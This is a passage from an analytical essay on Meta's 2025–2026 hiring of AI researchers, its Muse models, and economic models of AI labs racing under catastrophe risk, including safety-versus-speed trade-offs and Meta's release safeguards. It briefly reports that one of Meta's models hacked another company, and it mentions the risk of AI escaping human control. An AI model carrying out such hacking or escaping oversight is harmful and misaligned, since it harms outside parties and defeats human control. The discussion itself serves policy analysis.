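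Meta had not regained Llama's position among open models either. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a personal computer. But in late October the best models with published weights were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both Chinese, with 32 points each.

### Zuckerberg's admission about agents

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. In early 2026 Meta's executives were "super optimistic" about them, particularly Anthropic's Claude Code, and worried that Meta was changing too slowly. In May the company laid off about 10 percent of its workforce and moved about 7,000 employees into AI teams.

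That summer Zuckerberg told an internal meeting that agents' progress over at least four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". The Decoder quoted the remark from a recording Reuters had obtained. He also admitted that the restructuring had not been as "clean" as it could have been, and that Meta's bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". He expected more tangible results within three to six months.

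Wang replied on X that Zuckerberg had been talking about the whole industry, not Meta's models. That reading could fit the first remark but doesn't fit the others, because the restructuring was Meta's own and its executives had misjudged the timing. Wang also told staff that Meta's next model had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on benchmarks he did not specify, and promised a programming model as good as Claude Opus "pretty soon".

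Some of Meta's setbacks with agents had nothing to do with its researchers. Meta had bought Manus, a startup that makes an AI agent, for more than $2 billion, but in April 2026 the Chinese government ordered it to undo the purchase. ChinaTechNews' *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) reported in August that Manus was separating from Meta. Emily Dalton Smith, whom Meta had put in charge of overhauling its internal tools in April, left after about two months, according to Clubic's *Des nouvelles de chez Meta* (2026).

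Meta launched its Muse assistant on September 8, within Zuckerberg's deadline. *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026) reports that the assistant can, with permission, send email and shop online for its user. So by the fall Meta had an agent to sell to consumers. But the top four models on the hardest programming test in the October index came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Wang's promise about programming was still unfulfilled.

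### Who left in 2026 and who still came

Jiahui Yu, one of the eleven recruits in Zuckerberg's memo, announced on August 14, 2026 that he was leaving to start a company. He had helped set up TBD Lab and led its work on models that handle images and video as well as text. His team had produced Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Video since April, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026). The only reason Yu gave for leaving was that he had found something crucial to humanity's future that few people were exploring. Ruoming Pang, the former Apple team leader, had also left, according to the same article.

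| Person | At Meta | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Ethan Knight | Summer 2025 | Less than a month |
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 to September 2026 (second stay) | About 11 months |
| Ruoming Pang | July 2025 to August 2026 at the latest | 13 months at most |
| Jiahui Yu | About July 2025 to August 2026 | About 13 months |
| Yann LeCun | December 2013 to November 2025 | About 12 years |

Journalists report the departures of famous people but rarely write about those who stay, so this list makes turnover look worse than it was. Of the 20 recruits whom Meta or the press had named by early August 2025, at least two, Yu and Pang, had left a year later. If no one else left, the group lost 10 percent of its members in about 13 months. That would compare well with Meta as a whole, which lost 36 percent of new employees within two years, according to older figures from SignalFire. But others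 among the 20 may have left without much publicity.

Departures also make the campaign cheaper than the headline figures. If Pang's package was worth $200 million and vested evenly over four years, he would have earned at most about $54 million in 13 months. The actual amount depends on any signing bonus and on how much of the package came early. But a short stay also gives Meta less time to learn from the person. Yu at least stayed long enough to release several models.

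Meta could still recruit from its rivals. Luke Metz started at MSL in the last week of August and reported to Wang, according to Fried. It was his third move in about two years, counting his departure from OpenAI in 2024. By then Meta had competitive models as well as money to offer candidates, which probably made the job easier to accept than in the summer of 2025.

### The cost of people and the cost of equipment

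Even on a generous estimate, the recruits' pay equals less than 3 percent of Meta's capital spending. Fifty people at the reported top rate would cost about $5.6 billion from July 2025 through December 2026. Capital spending for 2025 and 2026 comes to about $212 billion, using the midpoint of Meta's October forecast of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026.

Adding the full $14.3 billion that Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI raises the total to almost $20 billion, or roughly 9 percent of capital spending, but this overstates the expense because Meta still owns the stake. Either way, infrastructure spending grew much faster than the pay of a few dozen people could. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, pointed out that Meta had raised the low end of its 2026 capital spending forecast at every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October.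 The expected increase over 2025, about $68 billion, is nearly five times what Meta paid for its Scale AI stake.

Meta cut thousands of ordinary jobs in May, partly to fund infrastructure, according to The Decoder, while it paid a small group of researchers extraordinary amounts. Bloomberg had reported that Meta was building a business to rent out its excess computing capacity. If Meta had more chips than it could use well, that weakened Zuckerberg's case for the high pay. But renting out capacity could also be a sensible precaution that lets Meta build early and still earn money from idle machines.

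### Did the recruits cause the recovery?

Muse Spark was a much better model for its time than Llama 4 had been, and it came from the organization that Meta had filled with recruits. But Meta had changed almost everything else about its AI work in those nine months, so the timing is weak evidence that the hiring caused the improvement.

Meta was likely to recover somewhat whatever it did. Zuckerberg started the campaign after an unusually bad result, and such results are usually partly due to bad luck that does not recur. Football clubs that dismiss a manager during a losing streak often improve for the same reason. The old team had planned Llama 4.1 and 4.2, and nobody knows how good a model it would have built by April 2026.

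Meta would also have had better methods to copy. In January 2025, less than three months before Llama 4 came out, DeepSeek published an account of how it trained its reasoning model. That was late for Llama 4 but early enough for anything Meta released in 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had far less money than Meta and no reported nine-figure pay packages, yet its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, two points more than Muse Wonder. Muse Wonder Full may have scored a little higher. So a lab could reach roughly Meta's level without such packages. They may still have been the quickest way for Meta to get there, since its problem was partly that its existing organization had not made good use of what it had.

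Compute is a weaker explanation for Muse Spark than for the models after it. Prometheus, the first of Meta's giant clusters, was not due until 2026, so much of the work on a model released that April must have run on older equipment, although Meta did add chips throughout 2025. Wang told staff that Muse Spark's successor, code-named Watermelon, used ten times as much compute. A better result from Watermelon could come from the extra compute alone, and outsiders could not tell how much the researchers had contributed.

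The effect of new leadership is the hardest to separate from the effect of the recruits, because Wang and Friedman were recruits themselves. Zuckerberg placed a small team near his office and gave it one clear task. The engineers behind Llama 4 might have done well under the same conditions.

Meta could answer much of this with an experiment. It could train one small model with the Llama 4 methods and another with the Muse methods, using the same amount of compute, and compare them on the same private tests. The difference would measure how much the better methods had helped without more chips. Meta could then add the new methods to the old model one at a time and look up who had proposed the most valuable ones. Hiring would deserve most of the credit if these mostly came from recruits and had not appeared in any published paper, but much less if they mostly came from DeepSeek's papers or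 from employees already at Meta before the campaign. The experiment would still miss some effects, such as a recruit stopping colleagues from pursuing a bad idea.

Outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence. Yu's departure offers some because he led a distinct area. If Meta's image and video models lose ground over the next year while its text models do not, that would suggest he mattered a great deal. Muse Wonder came out only two months after he left, too soon to judge the effect of his departure. Launch dates are also an imperfect measure of Meta's pace because the company may hold a model back before releasing it, as Wang has said it did with Muse for months.

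The recruits probably contributed to Muse Spark. Meta had no reasoning model in April 2025, hired people who had built such models at OpenAI, and had a respectable one within ten months. The evidence doesn't show how much the recruits contributed, and most of the improvement might have come without them, perhaps half a year later.

### Did the labs that lost people fall behind?

Meta hired at least ten researchers from OpenAI and only two from Anthropic, but there is little sign that OpenAI's greater losses caused it to lose ground to Anthropic. In October 2026, OpenAI's best model was one point behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index and ahead of it on the two science tests.

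OpenAI came first on a different set of tests, SemiAnalysis's GDPx, which has 206 tasks in fields where advanced AI is especially valuable, including chip design, biology, law and AI research. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra highest in late November, but found it poor at software engineering. The researchers considered Anthropic's Fable 5.2 clever but expensive.

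OpenAI might have been further ahead if it had kept the people who left, but nobody can test that. The loss was also small relative to its staff. Ten people are 1 percent of the roughly 1,000 researchers and engineers who received its special awards in August 2025, and OpenAI hired almost six people for each one who left that year. Replacing those who left and raising everyone's pay took money and attention, which benchmarks don't measure.

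Still, OpenAI's steady results are some evidence against the idea that a handful of researchers decide which lab wins. If each of the ten had been worth hundreds of millions of dollars to OpenAI, losing all of them within a few weeks should have visibly affected its results. The results fit better with the view that recruits are valuable mainly for what they know, since Meta could learn a great deal from them without OpenAI slowing down noticeably.

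Google is a less clear case. Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind the leader in October 2026, and Google DeepMind had been losing staff quickly. But more of the people who left went to Anthropic than to Meta, and some of the most prominent left only that summer, too late to have much effect on a model released by October. Researchers were moving between labs in every direction by then. Barret Zoph, who had co-founded Thinking Machines with Murati, left OpenAI for Google in the same month that Metz left OpenAI for Meta.

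## Whether falling behind makes a competitor speed up: models and an experiment

Meta reacted to a disappointing AI model by spending and hiring more. Another company in its position might have given up, and a single case can't show which reaction is normal. Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled how firms racing to win a patent react when they fall behind. More recent models apply similar ideas to AI labs and add the risk of a disaster.

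### When followers give up

In a patent race, firms pay for research until one makes the discovery and takes the prize. The losers get nothing for their money, so a firm that falls behind has good reason to quit. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny lead can make the other firm drop out.

Suppose the patent is valuable enough to repay one firm's research but not two firms'. Both firms gain experience at the same rate, but one started a week earlier. A firm becomes more likely to make the discovery as it gains experience, so at some point continuing becomes profitable even against a rival. The early starter reaches that point first and will not leave afterward, so the late starter can expect only losses from then on. The late starter can foresee this, so it drops out at the beginning, even if its chance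 of making the discovery is almost as good.

The follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader. This can happen if research comes in stages, because a firm with less experience may get lucky, finish the first stage early and become the favorite. It can also happen if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower can then pull ahead before the leader responds. In these versions, firms that are nearly level compete hard, but a firm drops out once it is far enough behind.

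In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro found similar results for a two-stage race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up. In these models, falling behind makes a firm slow down.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found a related pattern in whole industries. Innovation first rose and then fell as product-market competition increased. The explanation is that firms level with their rivals innovate to escape competition, while firms that are behind expect competition to take away the profits from catching up.

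Experiments give this theory mixed support. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), Kassab and Xie had pairs of people choose no, low or high research effort in each period. In theory, level players should both choose high effort, and a player two or more points behind should quit while the leader chooses low effort. As predicted, average effort was highest when players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. But Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (2002), which tested Harris and Vickers' model, found that leaders invested no more than followers unless the followers were far behind.

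AI research has both features that keep followers in the race. It advances in stages, such as the development of reasoning models, and labs keep their newest models private for a while. A lab that comes second can still sell its models, unlike the loser of a patent race. Meta could also afford losses that would ruin a startup. So under patent-race theory, a company like Meta has less reason to quit than most followers do.

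### Why a close follower is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

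A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to one another. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, but the second team limits how careful the winner can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose that much safety, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

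If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the lead raises that chance to 80 percent, because the leader can be more careful when the follower is far behind and poses little threat. Halving the enmity while keeping the original lead lowers the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 20 percent.

The result is different if each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* then chooses safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so a team with half the capability takes half the precautions. This supports the idea that weak competitors are more reckless. But a weak team is only guessing that it is behind and has not seen a rival pull ahead.

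More information and more teams can both increase the danger. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows any capabilities, even its own, and 67 percent if every team knows all of them. With five teams, the chances rise to 80 and 83 percent. The risk falls as *μ* rises, because skill then matters more than skipping precautions. But each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't slow down later if a rival does.

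### An experiment on falling behind

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers repeatedly choose between working safely and working faster but unsafely. Unsafe work carries a risk of losing everything. If it is 1.5 times as fast and a large prize is close, everyone does better when all work safely, as long as the risk is above 33 percent. But in a simulated population where developers copy those who succeed, safe work prevails only when the risk is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers end up taking risks that leave them all worse off.

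Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this model into a game for people recruited online. Each participant played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

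The player who had gone farthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

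Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the rates after the first round were almost identical, at 56.4 and 55.8 percent. They also expected players' general risk appetite, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict their choices in the race, but it did not. The 10 percent group, which they added after seeing how the first players behaved, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other two groups.

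The findings about position come from exploratory analysis, on questions the researchers chose after their main hypotheses had failed. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest predictor of a player's choice was the other player's last choice. If that was Unsafe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled.

The effect of position is much less clear. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step ahead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), which would lower a 50 percent chance to 43 percent. Without a control for the player's first-round choice, the coefficient was −0.238 and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

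The effect of being ahead also depended on the player's own last choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, an interaction term adds 0.466 (p = 0.011) to the coefficient. If the other player had chosen Safe, the combined coefficient is −0.296 + 0.466 = +0.170, so being ahead did not reduce Unsafe play in this group. The table gives the sums of the published coefficients for all four situations.

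| Previous round | Coefficient for one more step ahead | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.078 | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

Players chose Unsafe about 58 percent of the time, so the last two rows probably describe more than half of the decisions. Simpler regressions, which assumed that position had the same effect in every situation, gave it a slightly positive coefficient (0.065 or 0.106) that was not significant at the 5 percent level. The evidence is therefore weaker than the study's title suggests.

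But these results don't rule out a fear of falling behind. People who like to choose Unsafe get ahead by doing so, which makes leaders look like risk-takers. Controlling for the first-round choice only partly corrects for this. A better test would give some players a head start, as Kassab and Xie did, so that their position wouldn't depend on their earlier choices.

Followers also had good reason to take risks under the rules. A player one step behind an opponent who always chooses Safe gains half a step with each Unsafe choice, so it takes two Unsafe rounds to draw level and a third to lead. If the player chooses Unsafe only those three times in a nine-round race, the risk of a setback is 20 percent when the maximum risk is 60 percent. The player then has an 80 percent chance of keeping the prize, but would certainly lose it by always choosing Safe.

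If the opponent also switches to Unsafe, the follower can't close the gap. But the follower still earns 1.4 units more per round by choosing Unsafe, and losers never suffer setbacks. A follower in this game therefore risks little by doing so, whereas an AI disaster could also hurt companies that did not cause it.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population with four simple strategies, and the simulation reproduced the difference between the low-risk group and the other two groups. Two of the strategies copy the opponent's last move, but none of the four responds to being ahead or behind. The simulation therefore supports the finding that players imitate each other's risk-taking more than it supports the claim about falling behind.

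### How much of the speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares competing labs with labs under a rule that sets the same pace for all of them. The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Safety knowledge grows with time, so a slower takeoff is usually less dangerous.

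In Gan's main example, three competing labs take 18 months to get through this period, while a common rule would stretch it to 69 months. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent with competition and 6 percent under the rule.

A lab in this model accepts another month of delay if the delay reduces the total danger enough. Under the common rule, the required reduction is *r*, the monthly discount rate, because delay only postpones the labs' profits. For a competing lab, the required reduction is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much arriving early improves the odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake.

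With Gan's numbers, the requirement is 0.25 percent a month under the rule and about 8.3 percent for a competing lab. Of the 8.3 percent, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.50 from each lab's disregard for the danger it imposes on the other two, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize.

These figures rest on assumptions and do not measure how hard real labs are racing. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that competing labs spend half their compute on capability research. He then chose *κ* to make that spending profitable. The 7.5 percent is therefore how large the contest must be to explain the assumed speed. The fitted value implies that a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which seems plausible but was not estimated from market data.

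How much of the extra danger is due to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between competition and the common rule. Removing it after labs take full account of the danger their own research creates closes only 39 percent. The average of the two is 65 percent, which falls to 44 percent if the catastrophe risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

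| Case in Gan's model | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two competing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three competing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four competing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One of three labs slows to 0.06% | 35% at each of the other two | Differs by lab | 57% |

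When only one lab shows restraint, as in the last row, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the chance of catastrophe falls by only 27 percent as much as it would under the common rule. The restrained lab gives up most of its chance at the prize and still faces the danger that the others create.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about restraint. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the researchers work. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when another lab does, if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab would keep without it. The other lab's slowdown improves their odds of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe.

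In both models, adding competitors raises the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that when there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect building artificial general intelligence to do them more harm than good. A firm that stays out would still suffer in a disaster, so it may as well try to win. This gives a trailing lab a reason to continue even if it thinks the race is a mistake.

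### How the value of second place changes the answer

Gan assumes identical labs, so his results don't directly cover a trailing lab, but his formula for the prize can be applied to unequal labs. If a lab wins with probability *p*, arriving a month earlier raises that probability by about *κp*(1 − *p*). The table shows how much this adds to the lab's expected payoff, compared with the gain when two rivals are level. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth three times what a lab keeps if it loses. The last column assumes that a losing lab keeps nothing.

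| Lab's position | Gain per month, Gan's prize | Gain per month, winner takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months behind | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| Level | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 20 months ahead | 1.6% | 2.3% |

With Gan's prize, labs have the most reason to hurry when neither is ahead, as in the patent-race models. If the winner takes everything instead, the trailing lab has the most reason to hurry. Its expected payoff is small, so it has little to lose in a catastrophe, and a slightly better chance of winning is a large proportional gain. These calculations leave out the cost of research, which could still make a trailing lab quit.

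Different expectations about the value of second place may explain much of the disagreement over whether falling behind makes a company reckless. A company can accept staying behind if it expects to earn good money from the second- or third-best model, but not if it expects the first superintelligence to decide the whole competition. Zuckerberg wanted Meta to act as if superintelligence were two or three years away, which suggests that he gave the second possibility some weight, though Meta's advertising business would still be worth a great deal if Meta came second.

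### When a leader waits

Labs in Gan's model choose one research share and keep it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time, anywhere from pausing to racing. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm is above the threshold.

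Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium, which they call pacing, in which the leader can race to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pause until either the threshold or its rival catches up. If the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both pause until it reaches them and then advance with it.

The follower races at full speed even in this equilibrium because more capability brings it more profit, research costs it nothing, and it adds no danger while it remains behind. If it slowed down, the leader would also be less willing to wait. This result depends heavily on these assumptions. If research were expensive, as in the patent races, a distant follower might quit. If every lab's research added danger, as in Gan's model, the follower's speed would matter too.

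Whether the firms can pace themselves depends on the danger of racing. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* the speed of safety progress, on a scale where a racing firm's speed is 1. If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these two values, either can be an equilibrium.

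With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety progresses faster, at *g* = 0.9, the limits drop to 0.1 and 0.2. The firms can then sustain pacing at much lower levels of danger, because they give up less progress by waiting for safety when it moves almost as fast as they do.

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival that will always race earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down for a while, so it races, though the difference is only about 1.5 percent. If the rival would also hold back after catching up, slowing down becomes the better choice.

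Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its newest model for long enough, it can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing may work only if firms reveal their models quickly. Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could use it only to decide how many precautions to skip. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to check that a rival is holding back.

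### How hiring from a leader could change the danger

None of these models includes hiring a rival's researchers. But if recruits bring useful knowledge, a trailing lab that hires them catches up faster, and whether that makes the race safer depends on the model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead leaves the winner less room for precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that pauses for its rival has less time to wait, and the two can then hold back together. This requires labs to observe and respond to each other's progress. If they don't, hiring that closes the gap probably makes the race more dangerous.

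Hiring can also keep a company in the race when it would otherwise have dropped out. In Gan's main example, going from three competing labs to four raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent. This effect matters less for Meta, which had enough money to continue without its recruits. Hiring can remove a competitor too, if a startup loses so many founders that it stops trying to build frontier models. Armstrong and colleagues found that merging teams usually makes a race safer, and hiring most of a startup's staff is close to a merger.

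A leader that loses researchers may slow down, which would reduce the danger if the danger depends mainly on the best model. If safety progresses at half the leader's full speed, a 10 percent cut in the leader's speed would reduce the rate at which it pulls away from the safety threshold by 20 percent, from 0.5 to 0.4 of its full speed. But OpenAI showed no visible slowdown after losing at least ten people to Meta, so this effect was probably small in 2025. Bidding for researchers may also leave a leader with less money for compute, although part of the higher pay is in shares.

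The spread of knowledge could weaken the contest. In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because nobody can get ahead. Hiring spreads findings later and only to the hiring company, so most of the contest remains. Kassab and Xie's experiment suggests that partial sharing can speed up a race, since players invested more after gaining knowledge from an opponent's research. However, players gained this knowledge only in periods when both invested, so the game rewarded them for continuing to invest.

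Recruits may also bring better safety methods. In Gan's model, if safety research produces knowledge 25 percent faster at every lab, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 percent when the labs keep using 50 percent of their compute for capability research. But the labs respond by raising that share to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

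If only one trailing lab learned better safety methods, the benefit would be smaller, since the other labs' research would be as dangerous as before. The benefit also depends on whom the lab hires. Meta wanted people who could help it build stronger models, and its recruits' most valuable knowledge was probably about capability research. Some would also have known how their former employers tested models for dangerous behavior, but Meta would still have had to give them time and compute to use that knowledge.

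## Whether Meta slowed down

Meta postponed several models and products in 2025 and 2026, and its leaders later cited one of those delays as evidence of caution. However, there is little sign that Meta ever chose to slow its capability research.

### Three kinds of delay

A company may hold back a model because it is not good enough yet or because releasing it could be dangerous. In both cases researchers normally keep working, and they can use the unreleased model to help build the next one. The company slows its research only if it gives capability work less compute or fewer people, or stops a training run it could have finished.

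Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company delayed a release for safety or because the model was disappointing. They see only the missed date, and a company with a disappointing model would rather talk about safety. Delaying a release for safety can even speed up research, because chips that would have served customers become available for experiments.

| Date | Meta's decision | What kind of delay it was |
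|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Postpones Behemoth, then drops it | Weak model |
| August to October 2025 | Pauses most hiring and cuts 600 jobs | Reorganization, with no cuts in TBD Lab |
| January to October 2026 | Repeatedly raises the low end of its spending forecast | None; probably speeds up research |
| February to September 2026 | Works on the Muse assistant for seven months | Partly quality, partly safety |
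| March 2026 | Postpones Avocado | Probably a weak model |
| August 2026 | Gives its board power over release criteria | Could delay releases for safety |
| August 2026 | Says most compute should serve people | Could limit research, but sets no figure |

Meta's leaders were discussing whether to license Gemini around the time they postponed Avocado. They would have had little need for a rival's model if Avocado had been strong but dangerous.

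Meta's spending is the strongest sign that it did not slow down. In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a podcast interview, Zuckerberg recalled thinking "We haven't seen the models yet" at the end of 2025, when Meta was about to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion. Data centers also serve customers, so this sum doesn't directly measure research. But a company worried about the pace of progress would probably have wanted to see the models first.

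### How much of the Muse delay was about safety

The Muse assistant is the best candidate for a product that Meta delayed for safety. In September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had held it back for several months to make it safe and secure, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added.

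*Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (虎嗅网, 2026) presents, in Chinese, a longer account that Wang gave in a podcast interview. Early in 2026, Nat Friedman began using OpenClaw, a personal agent that was becoming popular. He told it that he wanted to drink more water, and it checked on him through a camera and praised him when he did. Wang said Friedman was both excited and frightened. Starting in February, a team at Meta built a prototype of its own agent in one or two weeks. The team then spent seven months fixing unstable models and a poor user experience, testing and training the assistant on a list of more than 100 abilities.

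Meta would have had to do most of this work for any product. Zuckerberg's explanation could still be true, because an assistant that misunderstands an instruction and emails the wrong person is both a bad product and a hazard. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026, he defined alignment as making sure that agents share their user's goals and values. Under that definition, almost any gain in reliability also counts as a gain in safety. But an agent that serves its user perfectly can still be dangerous if the user is a criminal.

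The assistant's quality was probably a large part of the reason for the delay. If several of the project's seven months were a safety delay, Meta must have had a usable assistant by about early summer, but that summer Zuckerberg told his staff that agents had progressed more slowly than he had expected.

Whether the assistant was finished matters because Zuckerberg, in the same essay, called even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". Holding back a finished product for several months would have been a real sacrifice for safety, and a much larger one than holding back an unfinished product. Test results from the spring could settle this by showing whether the assistant worked well but failed its safety checks. Either way, Meta released Muse Spark and its successors during those months, so the delay did not stop its work on models.

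### What Meta promised on safety

Zuckerberg published a short statement on personal superintelligence a month after founding the lab. He called the rest of the decade "likely to be the decisive period" for the technology's direction, according to VentureBeat. He also wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly. He emphasized the risk that superintelligence could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society", according to Fortune (2025). He proposed giving everyone access to it rather than slowing its development.

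Meta already had written rules for dangerous models in its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, but not be enough to make the attack possible, Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop developing it. But that version had no threshold for AI escaping human control, the danger Wang later warned about.

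In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI law.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Meta a D in both July and December 2025. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. A panel of outside experts grades the companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Because the institute, a nonprofit, has campaigned for a pause in AI development, the differences between companies are more informative than the low marks overall. Both editions came out before Muse Spark, so they cover Meta's policies and older models, not the new lab's models.

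In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He wrote that nobody, including himself, should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. The commitment is meaningful, although Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and can replace the directors.

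The board's new power applies only to releases. If the directors block a model, the lab can presumably still use it internally and train a stronger one. Zuckerberg described a very similar scenario as the most dangerous one: leading labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He also proposed that labs give the government copies of unfinished models, so officials could repair critical systems without delaying public release.

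Zuckerberg published the essay a few days after one of Meta's models hacked another company, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable than people. Platformer objected that Zuckerberg had redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, even though evidence of models misbehaving made control the more urgent problem. Zuckerberg agreed with part of this description, telling Axios that centralization worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about" (*Zuckerberg*, 2026).

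### Anthropic's proposal and the July letter

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called on the major labs to consider a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, arguing that AI systems might soon improve themselves faster than society could manage. Its proposal required several well-funded labs to agree, and it needed rules on what would start or end a pause and who would oversee it. Anthropic argued that if one lab paused alone, this would mostly change which company was in front. Dawn pointed out that Anthropic had withdrawn a safety pledge in February. After that change, Anthropic could release a risky model once a competitor had nearly caught up.

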